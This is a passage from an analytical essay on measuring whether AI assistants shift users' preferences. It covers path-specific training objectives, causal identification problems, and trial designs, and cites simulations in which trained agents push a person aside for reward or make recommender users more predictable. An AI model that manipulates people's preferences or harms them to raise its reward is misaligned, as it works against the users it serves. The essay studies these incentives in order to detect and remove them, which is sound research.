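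- a blocked route also leads from W to the outcome.

Experiments can identify the effect if there is no recanting witness and no hidden common cause links the variables in the model, but they cannot if there is a recanting witness. In the example, trust is the recanting witness. It affects the reward directly, which counts towards the score, and also through preference, which the designers have blocked. Calculating the score therefore requires the value trust would have under the action for the direct route and the value it would have under the default for the route through preference. The term compares this conflict to a witness in court who changes their story.

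Farquhar and colleagues cite this result but appear to state it backwards. They write that the effect is unidentifiable if and only if there is *no* such variable. They then give such a variable as an example of why their objective is not identifiable, so the "no" is probably a slip. *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) also states that the effect is identifiable only if there is no recanting witness.

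Avin and colleagues illustrate the criterion with AZT, a drug for people with AIDS. In their model, AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which patients treat with painkillers. Suppose researchers want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took antibiotics only as they would have without AZT. Pneumonia affects survival both directly and through antibiotics, so it is a recanting witness, and experiments cannot answer the question. They can answer the same question about painkillers, because in this model headaches affect survival only through painkillers.

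The proof uses two models much like those in the trust example. The treatment changes the value of the witness for everyone in the first model and for only a third of people in the second. Every experiment would give the same results in both models, but with one route blocked, the probability of a particular outcome is 1 in the first model and 5/6 in the second.

Avin and colleagues also show that every identifiable effect is equivalent to one that blocks only arrows leaving the action. This gives designers two ways to remove the witness. They could hold trust at its default value too, or they could block only the action's direct effect on preference and let preference respond to the trust the action produces. *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects* (Robins and Richardson, 2010) gives a formula for each option under Pearl's model. In the trust example,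 both options score 1 in both models.

However, neither option does what the designers wanted. The first gives the assistant no credit for earning Nora's trust by being reliable. The second rewards it for changing her preferences, as long as it does so through her trust.

### Assuming that two histories are independent

Even over one step, the experiments need an extra assumption to join their results. It is called cross-world independence, because it concerns what would happen to the same person in two incompatible "worlds", one with the action and one with the default. Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, explain it in detail. In the notation used here, it is

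R(a, z) ⫫ Z(ā) for every z

R(a, z) is the reward a person would give if the assistant took action a and their preference were z. The symbol ⫫ means "is independent of". The assumption is that this reward has nothing to do with the preference the person would have had under the default. If it holds, the average score is

E[R(a, Z(ā))] = Σ_z E[R | do(a, Z = z)] · P(Z = z | do(ā))

Suppose 40 per cent of people would prefer the assistant under the default and the other 60 per cent would prefer the friend. Suppose also that, under action a, the average reward is 8 when people are set to prefer the assistant and 3 when they are set to prefer the friend. The score is then 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 3 = 5. The rewards come from one experiment and the percentages from another. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) calls the independence assumption the missing link needed to combine such results.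 In practice, nobody can set a person's preference at will, so researchers would have to compare people who already have different preferences, which brings back ordinary confounding.

Andrews and Didelez describe a case in which the assumption fails without ordinary confounding. Researchers want to know how much knee replacement improves quality of life other than by making people walk faster. A hypothetical gene slows people's walking by damaging their natural knee joints. Surgery ends that effect because the new joint is artificial, but the gene also worsens scarring after surgery, which lowers quality of life.

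The gene affects walking only in people who don't have surgery and scarring only in people who do, so it doesn't confound the link between walking speed and quality of life in either group. But the researchers want to combine the quality of life people would have with surgery and the walking speed they would have without it, and the gene affects both. Their answer would therefore be wrong even if every assumption they could check within a single group held.

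An assistant's users could differ in a similar way. A dislike of being alone might make people prefer the assistant after ordinary replies, but make no difference after companion-style replies, which everyone comes to like. The same trait might make conversations more valuable only after companion-style replies.

Robins and Richardson criticize the assumption for this reason. It follows from Pearl's structural causal models with independent noise terms, but not from weaker models that make the same predictions about every experiment on the variables. Someone who adopts Pearl's model could therefore be wrong about the path-specific effect, and no experiment on those variables could reveal the mistake. To check the assumption directly, researchers would have to observe each person under the default, return them to their original state, and then observe them under the action with their preference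 set to what it was under the default, but Nora cannot return to the state she was in before the assistant replied.

Robins and Richardson do not wholly reject such quantities. They point out that many experiments that could in principle settle a causal question are impossible or unethical, so the line between testable and untestable claims is less sharp than critics suggest. They also analyse an example Pearl used to defend path-specific effects. Suppose nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, while the rest of a cigarette affects the heart in other ways without changing blood pressure. The effect of smoking that does not run through blood pressure is then the effect of a nicotine-free cigarette, which a trial could measure.

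*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) develops this idea into a general theory that avoids cross-world quantities. For an assistant, the two components might be the warmth of a reply and the advice it contains. If warmth affected the month's reward only by changing preferences, and advice did not change preferences, a company could estimate the path-specific score by testing replies with new advice and the old level of warmth. But advice that ends a quarrel probably makes Nora trust the assistant more. If warmth and advice both affect trust, the trial measures the effect of a new kind of reply, which may not equal that score.

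With a recanting witness, even independent noise terms are not enough. Robins and Richardson consider two further assumptions, either of which would be. The first is that a person's trust under the action is independent of their trust under the default, which would make the score in the trust example 0.5. The second is that people keep the same order of trust under both, which would make it 1. The experiments fit both assumptions equally well, and Robins and Richardson advise against adopting either just to get an answer.

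### Drawing preferences from the baseline distribution

Many researchers respond to a recanting witness by changing the quantity. *Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding* (2022) notes that much recent work has turned to randomized interventional effects. Applied to the assistant, the idea is to give everyone the action, then score each person with a preference drawn at random from the distribution that the default would produce:

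Σ_z E[R | do(a, Z = z)] · P(Z = z | do(ā))

This is the same sum as before, but we no longer interpret it as describing people with their own baseline preferences, so it doesn't require cross-world independence. In the trust example, a randomly drawn preference matches a person's trust half the time, so the score is 0.5 in both models, and experiments identify it.

The natural shifts reward already has this form, so it is easier to estimate than Farquhar and colleagues' objective. But as with the users split between ratings of 2 and 8, the score is the same whether or not an action suits each person's baseline preference.

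The two quantities are easy to confuse because they often share a name. *Interpretational errors in statistical causal inference* (2023) lists "generated", "stochastic" and "interventional" effects among the names for the randomized version, and some authors have called it "natural", the usual name for the nested version. Robins and Richardson criticize a 2006 paper by Didelez and colleagues for using "natural" this way, because it gives a different quantity the same name. The 2006 paper also leaves the effect undefined if drawing preferences at random changes the average outcome under the default, as it does in the trust example, where the default's average reward falls from 1 to 0.5.

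Designers who use random draws therefore have to use them for every action they compare. If they scored the default with people's own preferences and the action with drawn ones, the default would score 1 and the action 0.5, even in the model where the action changes nobody's preferences.

Drawing preferences from people who resemble Nora can bring the two quantities closer. Suppose a questionnaire completed beforehand predicts each person's trust under the default with 90 per cent accuracy, and researchers draw only from people with the same answers. If the action does not change trust, the drawn preference matches a person's trust with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the action reverses trust, the probability is 0.18. These values are much closer to the true scores of 1 and 0, and researchers can tell the two models apart using experiments that record the questionnaire answers.

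### Two simulations

Farquhar and colleagues tested their objective in two simulated worlds whose equations they knew, so they could calculate what would have happened under the default.

In the first, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1. A short path gives 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push them into a river. An agent trained normally pushes the person and collects 10. The researchers then treated the person's position as the delicate state and scored each plan as if the person stayed where they were. Pushing no longer helped, so the agent took the long path and collected 1.

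The researchers also gave the agent a 10 per cent chance of acting at random at each step. It sometimes pushed the person by accident and then deliberately used the short path, which raised its average reward to 1.43. Farquhar and colleagues say this behaviour is often desirable, because the agent adapts to changes without causing them on purpose. An assistant trained in the same way would have no reason to make Nora dependent on it, but if it did so by accident, it would then use her dependence.

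The second simulation used a recommender from earlier work by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in the articles they saw, and those who clicked became more likely to return. Twenty neural networks learned to predict clicks, and every ten steps the best ones replaced the worst. This selection favoured networks that had made their users more predictable. The researchers treated preferences as delicate but considered it acceptable for the system to influence users' loyalty to the platform.

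To remove the incentive, the researchers changed the score that decided which networks survived. The new score counted the clicks each network would have received under one of three assumptions about users' preferences: they stayed as they were at the start, changed as simulated under random recommendations, or moved slightly towards the user's favourite topic at each step. All three versions reduced the drift in preferences by similar amounts over 2,000 steps, with little effect on accuracy or on how loyalty changed. The random-recommendation baseline did slightly better than the two cruder ones. The changes added less than 15 per cent to training time.

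The researchers also tried an older method that moves the networks to different groups of users at every step. This reduced drift at first, but it also made the networks more accurate, and users' preferences eventually drifted further.

Preferences still drifted under all three versions of the objective, and drifted somewhat even under random recommendations. An accurate recommender shows people the same topics more often, so it speeds up the drift even if nothing rewards it for doing so.

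### Whether a wrong baseline still helps

Farquhar and colleagues accept that estimates of the baseline will sometimes be inaccurate, but argue that all their approximations still remove the incentive to control the delicate state. This limited argument is sound, because the assistant gains nothing by changing Nora's real preference if the score uses one it cannot affect. In the quarrel example, the companion-style reply scores 3 plus the baseline preference and the advice scores 5 plus the same number, so the advice scores higher whether the designers set the baseline at 2, 4 or 6.

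A wrong baseline can still change what the assistant does. Suppose instead that a long evening conversation is worth as many points as Nora's preference for the assistant, while a short piece of advice is always worth 5. With her true baseline of 4, the assistant gives the advice. If the designers estimate her baseline from people who have already used assistants for months and get 6, it has the long conversation. Many such evenings may then raise her real preference to 6, even though the assistant had no incentive to raise it.

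The recommender simulation somewhat supports the defence, since two crude baselines worked nearly as well as the better one. But the simulator could calculate how many clicks any set of preferences would produce, whereas a company would have to learn that relationship from data. An objection by the researchers Armstrong and Gorman applies when the relationship is learned. As Farquhar and colleagues summarize it, a system might systematically influence a delicate state that shares information with the reward, even when it has no incentive to do so.

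In the quarrel example, suppose people who receive companion-style replies also start writing longer messages. In the company's records, everyone who writes short messages has a preference of 4 and gives a monthly rating of 4, and everyone who writes long messages has a preference of 7 and gives a rating of 7. A model that predicts the rating from the preference and a model that predicts it from message length would both fit every record perfectly.

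The path-specific objective needs a prediction for someone who writes long messages but still has a preference of 4. The first model predicts a rating of 4, so the companion-style reply scores 7 and the advice scores 9. The second model predicts a rating of 7, so the companion-style reply scores 10 and beats the advice, as it did under ordinary training. The designers have replaced Nora's preference with the correct baseline value, but the second model uses message length as a substitute for her preference.

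This is a failure of overlap, because the records contain nobody with the combination the objective requires. *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (2022) notes that researchers have paid much less attention to overlap for effects that run through an intermediate variable than for total effects. A few people with the missing combination would help only if they resembled everyone else. The company may learn little about Nora from someone who writes long messages to the assistant about work but takes every personal problem to a friend.

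Farquhar and colleagues say their method of removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate state is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable state to a puzzle box, which opens if someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already hold them against pressure from many directions. But they acknowledge that stability seems hard to prove, though one harmful example can disprove it.

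Their simulated users were not stable, and Nora's preference for confiding in the assistant may not be either. She formed it recently, and few people in her life are trying to change it back. If the replies that suit her best tonight also draw her away from her friend, an assistant with no incentive to change her preferences will still change them.

Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe a case, the "writer's curse", in which even a perfect baseline fails. In their example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy, but he never pursues it. His AI assistant could motivate him to do so, but once he became a poet, he would come to hate the life and would rate each further step at −10.

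Without the assistant, Derek would keep his ambition. An assistant scored by his baseline preferences therefore does best by turning him into a poet and keeping him one, although this gives him preferences he would never otherwise have had. The assistant pushes him because of the baseline, even though the baseline is exactly right. Carroll and colleagues group the objective of Farquhar and colleagues with the natural shifts reward, and warn that such objectives can lead to influence away from a person's natural path.

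The two groups of researchers define an incentive differently. For Farquhar and colleagues, an assistant has an incentive to change Derek's preferences if the change helps it score. It has none here, because it would score just as well if he still wanted to be a poet. For Carroll and colleagues, it has an incentive if every best policy changes his preferences, which is the case here.

A company that trains its assistant with a path-specific objective can therefore truthfully say that it never rewarded the assistant for changing Nora's preferences. But Nora complains that the assistant did change them, and the training objective is not evidence of whether it did.

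## What randomized experiments can and cannot recover

The most direct evidence about a baseline path comes from people who live under the baseline policy. If researchers assign the assistant at random, the people who go without it show how preferences develop in its absence, and the researchers don't need a theory of how preferences change or a list of confounders. What they learn depends on what they randomize, such as who gets the assistant, when people get it or which reply it sends.

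### A group that goes without the assistant

Suppose a company recruits people who have never used an AI assistant, gives one to a random half of them, and asks everyone for a rating each month. The average rating in month t among those without the assistant estimates E[Y_t(0)], the average baseline path. The difference between the two groups' averages estimates the assistant's average effect up to that month. If the company recorded people's traits at the start, it can make the same comparison within a subgroup, such as people who live alone. These estimates are reliable if people do as assigned, one person's assignment doesn't affect another's answers, everyone keeps answering, and the rating scale means the same thing in both groups.

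The trial has to recruit people before they start using an assistant, because taking it away from current users measures only the effect of losing it. As assistants spread, fewer people will have never used one, and those who remain will probably be less like Nora.

People who volunteer for a trial may also differ from people who install an assistant on their own. Researchers can partly address this by asking all participants which option they would choose before randomly assigning them. They can then estimate the average effect separately for people who would have chosen the assistant, as Nora did.

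### How traits measured beforehand narrow the range

In the flawless trial described earlier, 60 per cent of people with the assistant and 40 per cent of those without it preferred the AI, so the share whom the assistant led to prefer the AI could be anything from 20 to 60 per cent. Suppose everyone in that trial had first filled in a questionnaire about how hard they find it to confide in people, and their answers split them into two equal groups.

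| | Prefer the AI with the assistant | Prefer the AI without it | Share moved towards the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find it hard to confide in people | 95% | 75% | 20–25% |
| Find it easy | 25% | 5% | 20–25% |
| Everyone | 60% | 40% | 20–25% |

Without the assistant, only 25 per cent of people who find it hard would prefer the friend, so the assistant can have moved at most 25 per cent of them towards the AI. Even with the assistant, only 25 per cent of people who find it easy prefer the AI, so the same upper limit applies. The lower limit in each group is 20 per cent, because the share who prefer the AI is 20 points higher with the assistant than without it. Across everyone, the assistant therefore moved between 20 and 25 per cent towards the AI and at most 5 per cent away from it.

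The questionnaire would help even more with Nora's complaint. Without it, if she was in the trial, received the assistant and now prefers it, the chance that she would not have preferred it otherwise is between 33 and 100 per cent. If the questionnaire shows that she finds it easy to confide in people, the chance is between 20/25 and 25/25, or 80 to 100 per cent. If she finds it hard, the chance is between 20/95 and 25/95, or 21 to 26 per cent.

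How much a trait narrows the range depends on how well it predicts people's answers. If the rates were 70 and 50 per cent in one group and 50 and 30 per cent in the other, the range would be 20 to 50 per cent. A trait unrelated to the answers, such as eye colour, would leave the range at 20 to 60 per cent.

Grouping people by a trait can also reveal effects in opposite directions. Suppose the assistant raises the share who prefer the AI from 30 to 90 per cent in one half of the population and lowers it from 50 to 30 per cent in the other. The overall rates are still 60 per cent with the assistant and 40 per cent without it, but the assistant must have moved at least 10 per cent of all people away from the AI. The group rates therefore rule out monotonicity, the assumption that the assistant moves nobody away from the AI, while the overall rates alone could not.

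Adding more traits eventually makes the groups so small that the range can look narrow just by chance. If, without the assistant, 75 per cent of people in a group would prefer the AI, there is a 42 per cent chance that all three people in a random sample would. An analyst who took that sample's 100 per cent as the figure for the whole group would wrongly conclude that the assistant could not have moved anyone in it towards the AI.

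### People who chose a listener and were assigned one at random

In two experiments, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*) asked participants to recall a significant emotional experience from the past month and choose whether to discuss it with an AI or with another participant, who was a stranger. The researchers then ignored the choice, randomly assigned each participant a listener for a five-minute text chat, and told them whether it was an AI or a person. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. Human listeners received the same instructions as the models to be supportive and empathetic.

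Afterwards, participants chose a listener for their next significant emotional experience. Of the 529 people who had talked to an AI, 70.1 per cent chose an AI, compared with 45.5 per cent of the 415 who had talked to a person. The difference went in the same direction whether people had first chosen an AI or a human. By Tian and Pearl's bounds, between 25 and 55 per cent of people would choose an AI after talking to an AI but a human after talking to a human.

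Everyone in these experiments had a conversation, so the gap of about 25 points could arise because talking to an AI made people more likely to choose an AI, or because talking to a stranger made them more likely to choose a stranger. The second effect seems to account for most of the gap. After the chats, the share choosing an AI had risen from 68 to 70 per cent among people who talked to an AI, and had fallen from 62 to 46 per cent among those who talked to a stranger.

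The two questions were worded slightly differently, so these changes are only rough. But the wording changed in the same way for both groups, and their changes still differ by about 19 points. This is good support for Shi and colleagues' claim that interacting with AI made people more willing to choose it again, when the comparison is with talking to a stranger. It is much less clear that an AI chat had this effect compared with no chat at all.

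People may also have changed their choice because they corrected a belief. After talking to an AI, participants rated its emotional support 1.07 points higher on a 7-point scale than they had expected to. Those who had first chosen a human now rated the AI's support about as highly as those who had first chosen the AI had expected to. After talking to a person, participants found human listeners 1.23 points less judgmental than they had expected. Someone could choose differently after learning this even if they still wanted the same things from a listener.

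The assignment was not perfectly random. The software switched people to the AI if it could not find them a human partner within three minutes. In one experiment, an error also sent a batch of 50 people to the AI. The researchers partly corrected this by discarding 34 of them at random and recruiting 34 more people for the human condition. After assignment, they excluded about 23 per cent of people in the human condition, counting both speakers and listeners, but only 11 per cent in the AI condition, for reasons that included technical problems, very short chats and partners who left. The researchers report that including everyone who talked with their assigned partner made no substantial difference.

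These experiments measured a choice right after one short chat, and the human option was a stranger. Nora's preference developed over six months, and her alternative is a close friend.

### A month of daily conversations

Shi and colleagues also ran a 28-day trial with OpenAI in which people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned participants to talk about personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked, and varied whether they used text or one of two kinds of voice. At the start and end, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and they could choose both a chatbot and a human.

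| Topic of the daily conversations | Chose AI: start | Chose AI: end | Chose a human: start | Chose a human: end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |
| All 981 people analysed | 25.4% | 31.9% | 82.1% | 76.5% |

After adjusting for people's first answers, the odds of choosing AI at the end were 3.0 times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal group (95 per cent confidence interval 2.1 to 4.4). In the open-ended group they were 2.3 times as high (1.6 to 3.3). The odds of choosing a human were 0.56 times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal group. The open-ended group also chose humans less often at the end than the non-personal group, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

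The trial compared kinds of AI use and had no arm without AI. It provides good evidence that a month of personal conversations moves people further towards AI than a month of non-personal ones, but it does not show how people would have changed without ChatGPT. The share choosing AI in the personal group rose by 11.6 points. The effect of the conversations was 6.6 points if that share would have risen by 5 anyway, as people heard more about AI from friends and the news, and 15.6 points if it would have fallen by 4.

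The non-personal group also used ChatGPT every day, so the fact that it barely changed doesn't establish that little would have happened without AI. Perhaps a month of asking ChatGPT for facts made these people think of it as a reference tool and prevented a rise that would otherwise have occurred.

The groups also differed before the conversations began, when 31.6 per cent of the personal group and 20.2 per cent of the non-personal group chose AI. With groups of about 330 people, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a hundred trials. Dropout may explain the gap, since only 981 of the 1,911 people who completed the first survey were in the final analysis. People who dislike telling a machine about personal matters were probably more likely to quit the personal group, so those who remained may have been unusually open to AI. The researchers adjusted for the first answer,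 but people who gave the same answer could still differ in how readily they would change it.

The researchers also measured 13 behaviours within the conversations. Twelve of them, including people sharing problems and the AI validating feelings, were associated with a higher chance of choosing AI at the end and a lower chance of choosing a human. But the researchers didn't randomize these behaviours. ChatGPT validates feelings when people express them, and people who express more feelings may have been more likely to move towards AI anyway.

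### People who leave and people who find a substitute

Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but comparing only the people who remain at the end can still bias the result. Suppose an assistant has no effect on preferences, and 50 of the 100 people in each group end up preferring the AI to a friend. If 20 of those who prefer the friend quit the assistant group because its daily tasks annoy them, and nobody quits the other group, 50 of the remaining 80 people in the assistant group, or 62.5 per cent, prefer the AI. The assistant then seems to raise the share by 12.5 percentage points.

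Researchers can calculate how much difference the missing answers could make. Suppose a fifth of each group stops answering in the 60/40 trial, and the rates among the rest are still 60 and 40 per cent. Between 48 and 68 per cent of the whole assistant group then prefer the AI, depending on how many of the missing people do. The range for the other group is 32 to 52 per cent, so the assistant's effect lies between −4 and 36 percentage points. If half of each group were missing, which is roughly the loss in the 28-day trial, the range for the effect would be 100 points wide. Researchers can narrow it only by making assumptions about why people left.

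People assigned to go without the assistant may use something else instead. Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, suggest how common this substitution can be. They estimated the effect of recommendations by studying sudden surges of visits to one product when the products recommended beside it had no surge of their own. They found that at least 75 per cent of clicks on recommendations would probably have happened without them, because people would have reached the products in other ways, such as by searching. That figure is old and concerns shopping, but Nora also had other places to take her problems, including other companies' assistants.

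Suppose an assistant raises people's ratings by 3 points, and half of the control group uses an equally effective competitor. The trial then shows a difference of 1.5 points. This correctly measures what this assistant adds when competitors are available, but it is only half the effect of using an assistant rather than none.

To estimate the larger figure, researchers can divide the difference in ratings by the difference in use: 1.5/(1 − 0.5) = 3. This assumes that the assignment affects ratings only through whether people use some assistant, and that nobody uses one because the researchers told them not to. The result applies to people who would use an assistant only if the trial gave them one. If Nora would have installed a competitor's assistant, she is not one of them, and the trial provides no evidence about how she would have fared without any assistant.

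### Giving each person both treatments

A crossover trial gives each person both treatments, one after the other, in random order. This lets researchers compare the same person with and without the assistant, as Nora wants, but only if the effect of the first treatment has worn off by the time they measure the effect of the second.

Suppose that everyone would stay at 2 on Nora's scale without the assistant, that using it for six months adds 3 points, and that a share c of that gain remains six months after people stop using it.

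| Order | Rating after the first six months | Rating after the next six months | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant, then none | 5 | 2 + 3c | 3 − 3c |
| None, then assistant | 2 | 5 | 3 |

The average apparent effect is 3 − 1.5c. If the gain disappears completely, c is 0 and the trial gives the correct 3 points. If the gain is permanent, c is 1 and the trial gives 1.5, because people who had the assistant first have a rating of 5 in both periods and so appear unaffected by it. Comparing the two groups after the first six months still gives 5 − 2 = 3, but that is an ordinary two-group trial.

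Researchers often leave a gap between treatments, called a washout period. If half of the remaining gain disappears each month, an eighth is left after three months. But if Nora has learned that typing suits her better than talking, no gap is long enough. A crossover works better for effects that fade quickly, such as a change in her mood after an evening's conversation.

Li, Liang and colleagues used this design in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* to compare three versions of an exercise-coaching chatbot prompted for different levels of empathy. Participants switched versions every week for six weeks. Their step counts rose over time regardless of the version, and the versions' average ratings did not differ significantly. Participants' intention to follow the advice and their confidence in doing so improved slightly faster with the most empathetic version than with the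 least.

The researchers acknowledge that the effects of one version may carry over to the next, so they also looked at changes within each week. That does not solve the problem, because an earlier version's effect can keep growing or fading during the following week. The three sequences also followed the same cycle, each starting with a different version. After the first week, the most empathetic version always followed the standard one, so its effect in those weeks cannot be separated from the after-effects of the standard version. Adding sequences in reverse order would have helped. Of the 33 people who began, 16 dropped out before trying all three versions, and the analysis covers only 13.

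The second period of a crossover can still measure how long a change lasts if another group goes without the assistant throughout. In the example, that group stays at 2 and people who have given up the assistant are at 2 + 3c, so researchers can calculate c from the difference. This could show whether Nora's preference would probably persist if she stopped using the assistant, but not what it would have been if she had never started.

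### Randomizing one reply at a time

A company can also run a micro-randomized trial, in which everyone keeps using the assistant and a coin toss before each reply decides whether it is companion-style or ordinary. The style then does not depend on anything hidden about the person, and isolated people get both styles.

Randomizing the style of each reply identifies the average effect of one reply's style on what happens next, such as whether the person writes again the following evening. This works even for Nora alone. If she gets 90 replies of each style over six months, comparing the evenings that follow them estimates the average effect on her, with a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Earlier replies may have changed her, but they don't bias the comparison because a new coin toss decides the style each evening.

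This estimate averages over evenings in a life that already includes about 90 companion-style replies, so it does not show how Nora would have developed with only ordinary replies. To estimate that directly, researchers would need people who got an ordinary reply every time, but after just 20 coin tosses that would be true of only about one user in a million. They could instead model how effects build up, or assign each person one style for the full six months. Neither randomizing each reply nor assigning one style throughout would show how Nora would have developed without an assistant, because every reply in both experiments comes from one.

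### Using the randomness already in the system

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so ordinary use already resembles a series of small experiments. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, show how to use this randomness. The company has to record the reply a person saw, what they did next, at least one other reply they could have received, and how likely each reply was.

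In the simplest case, the system writes two drafts and sends one at random. Let V = 1 if the reply that went out was companion-style and V = 0 if it was ordinary, and let V^N describe the unsent draft in the same way. The average effect of sending the companion-style draft, where the two drafts differ in style, is

E[Y | V = 1, V^N = 0] − E[Y | V = 0, V^N = 1]

Pairs in which both drafts have the same style reveal nothing about the effect of style, so analysts leave them out.

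The method can remove confounding from variables that nobody recorded. In the earlier example, 90 per cent of isolated users and 10 per cent of others received companion-style replies, and a simple comparison showed a rise of 38 points, although the true effect was a fall of 10. Suppose the system independently draws two drafts for each person, using the same probabilities of a companion-style reply. The drafts differ in style for 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18 per cent of isolated users and for the same share of other users.

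Half of the people with mixed drafts are therefore isolated, whichever draft was sent. The share who prefer the AI is (70 + 10)/2 = 40 per cent if the companion-style draft was sent and (80 + 20)/2 = 50 per cent if the ordinary one was. Comparing the two gives the correct fall of 10 points, even though the analyst never knew who was isolated.

If the system is more likely to send one draft than the other, analysts give more weight to the outcomes of less likely replies. If nobody saved these probabilities, analysts can rerun the model on the same conversation and count how many new replies it takes to get, for example, five in the style the person received. If it takes 20, the estimated weight is 20/5 = 4, which corresponds to a probability of about one in four. Athey and colleagues prove that this weight is right on average and find that five to ten matches usually keep the added uncertainty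 small.

The repeated runs must use the same model version, instructions and randomness settings as the original conversation. Analysts can partly check this by comparing the new replies with the original ones. Among conversations in which 30 per cent of the new replies are companion-style, about 30 per cent of the original replies should be too.

The method depends on overlap. If every draft for isolated users is companion-style, those users have no mixed pairs, and the estimate covers only other users. The estimate also measures the effect of companion-style replies as this system writes them. If those replies tend to be longer and contain less advice, the estimate includes the effects of length and missing advice as well as warmth.

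Athey and colleagues treat each reply as an experiment on one person and set aside how earlier replies affect later ones. In principle, one could use their method to estimate how a single reply in January affects a rating in June, but the effect would probably be tiny. If ratings have a standard deviation of 2.5 points and one reply changes them by a hundredth of a point, detecting the effect would take about a million people for each reply style, and the estimate would cover only one reply among hundreds.

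### Telling a changed user from a changed system

Even in a trial with a control group, the effect in the first few weeks may not last. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment on Microsoft's news page that replaced a button for Outlook.com with one that opened a mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28 per cent, but the increase shrank quickly each day. The researchers think that confused users kept clicking in the hope of reaching their usual page, then learned that the button had changed. An effect can also grow as people get used to something and find more uses for it. A rise in preference for AI measured at 28 days could later shrink or grow.

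One way to measure such changes is to randomly assign some people to get a feature at the beginning and others to get it later. Researchers then compare the two groups in the same period, when both have the feature but one has had it for longer. Sadeghi and colleagues prefer a simpler method, which tracks how the gap between an ordinary treatment group and control group changes. This method doesn't need groups that start at different times, but its estimates are more easily biased if the feature's effect varies with the season. They also warn against sorting people by how many days they have used a feature, because those with the most days are likely to be the most loyal users.

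The longer Nora uses a personalized assistant, however, the more she gets used to it and the more it stores about her. *Causal Estimation of User Learning in Personalized Systems* (Munro, Jones and colleagues, 2023) shows that these combined changes bias a common experiment for measuring change in users, which compares people who get a feature every day with people who get it for the first time that day. The paper proposes designs that also intervene on the personalization, so that researchers can separately estimate how much of an effect comes from users learning and how much comes from the system adapting to them.

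Such an intervention could erase or withhold an assistant's memory of a user. Suppose a company randomly assigns people to four groups and, in month six, counts how many evenings a week they spend with the assistant.

| Group | Evenings a week in month six |
|---|---|
| Six months of use, with memory | 5 |
| Six months of use, with the memory erased at the start of month six | 4 |
| Six months of use, with no memory at any time | 3 |
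| First use in month six, with no memory | 2 |

Of the 3 extra evenings, 1 disappears when the assistant's memory is erased, so it depends on what is currently stored in it about the user. The other 2 remain, so they reflect changes in the users. People whose assistant never had a memory changed by only 1 evening, so personalized conversations account for the other 1 of those 2. Comparing only the first and last groups would attribute all 3 evenings to changes in the users.

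Erasing the memory may annoy people, in which case the 4 is too low and the current memory seems to matter more than it does. The distinction still helps interpret Nora's behaviour. If she would go back to her friend once the assistant's memory of her was erased, she may have been choosing the listener who knew more about her, and what she wants from a listener may not have changed.

A change of model causes a similar problem. If the company replaces the model in month three, people who started before then have used both versions, but those who start later have used only the new one. The difference between the groups combines the effect of longer use with the effect of having used the old model. Keeping one version running for the whole trial avoids this, but the results then describe a product that most people may no longer use. Shi and colleagues found a shift in the same direction with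 GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.6 in their short experiments. Their 28-day trial used only GPT-4o, so it doesn't show whether a month with another model would move people as far.
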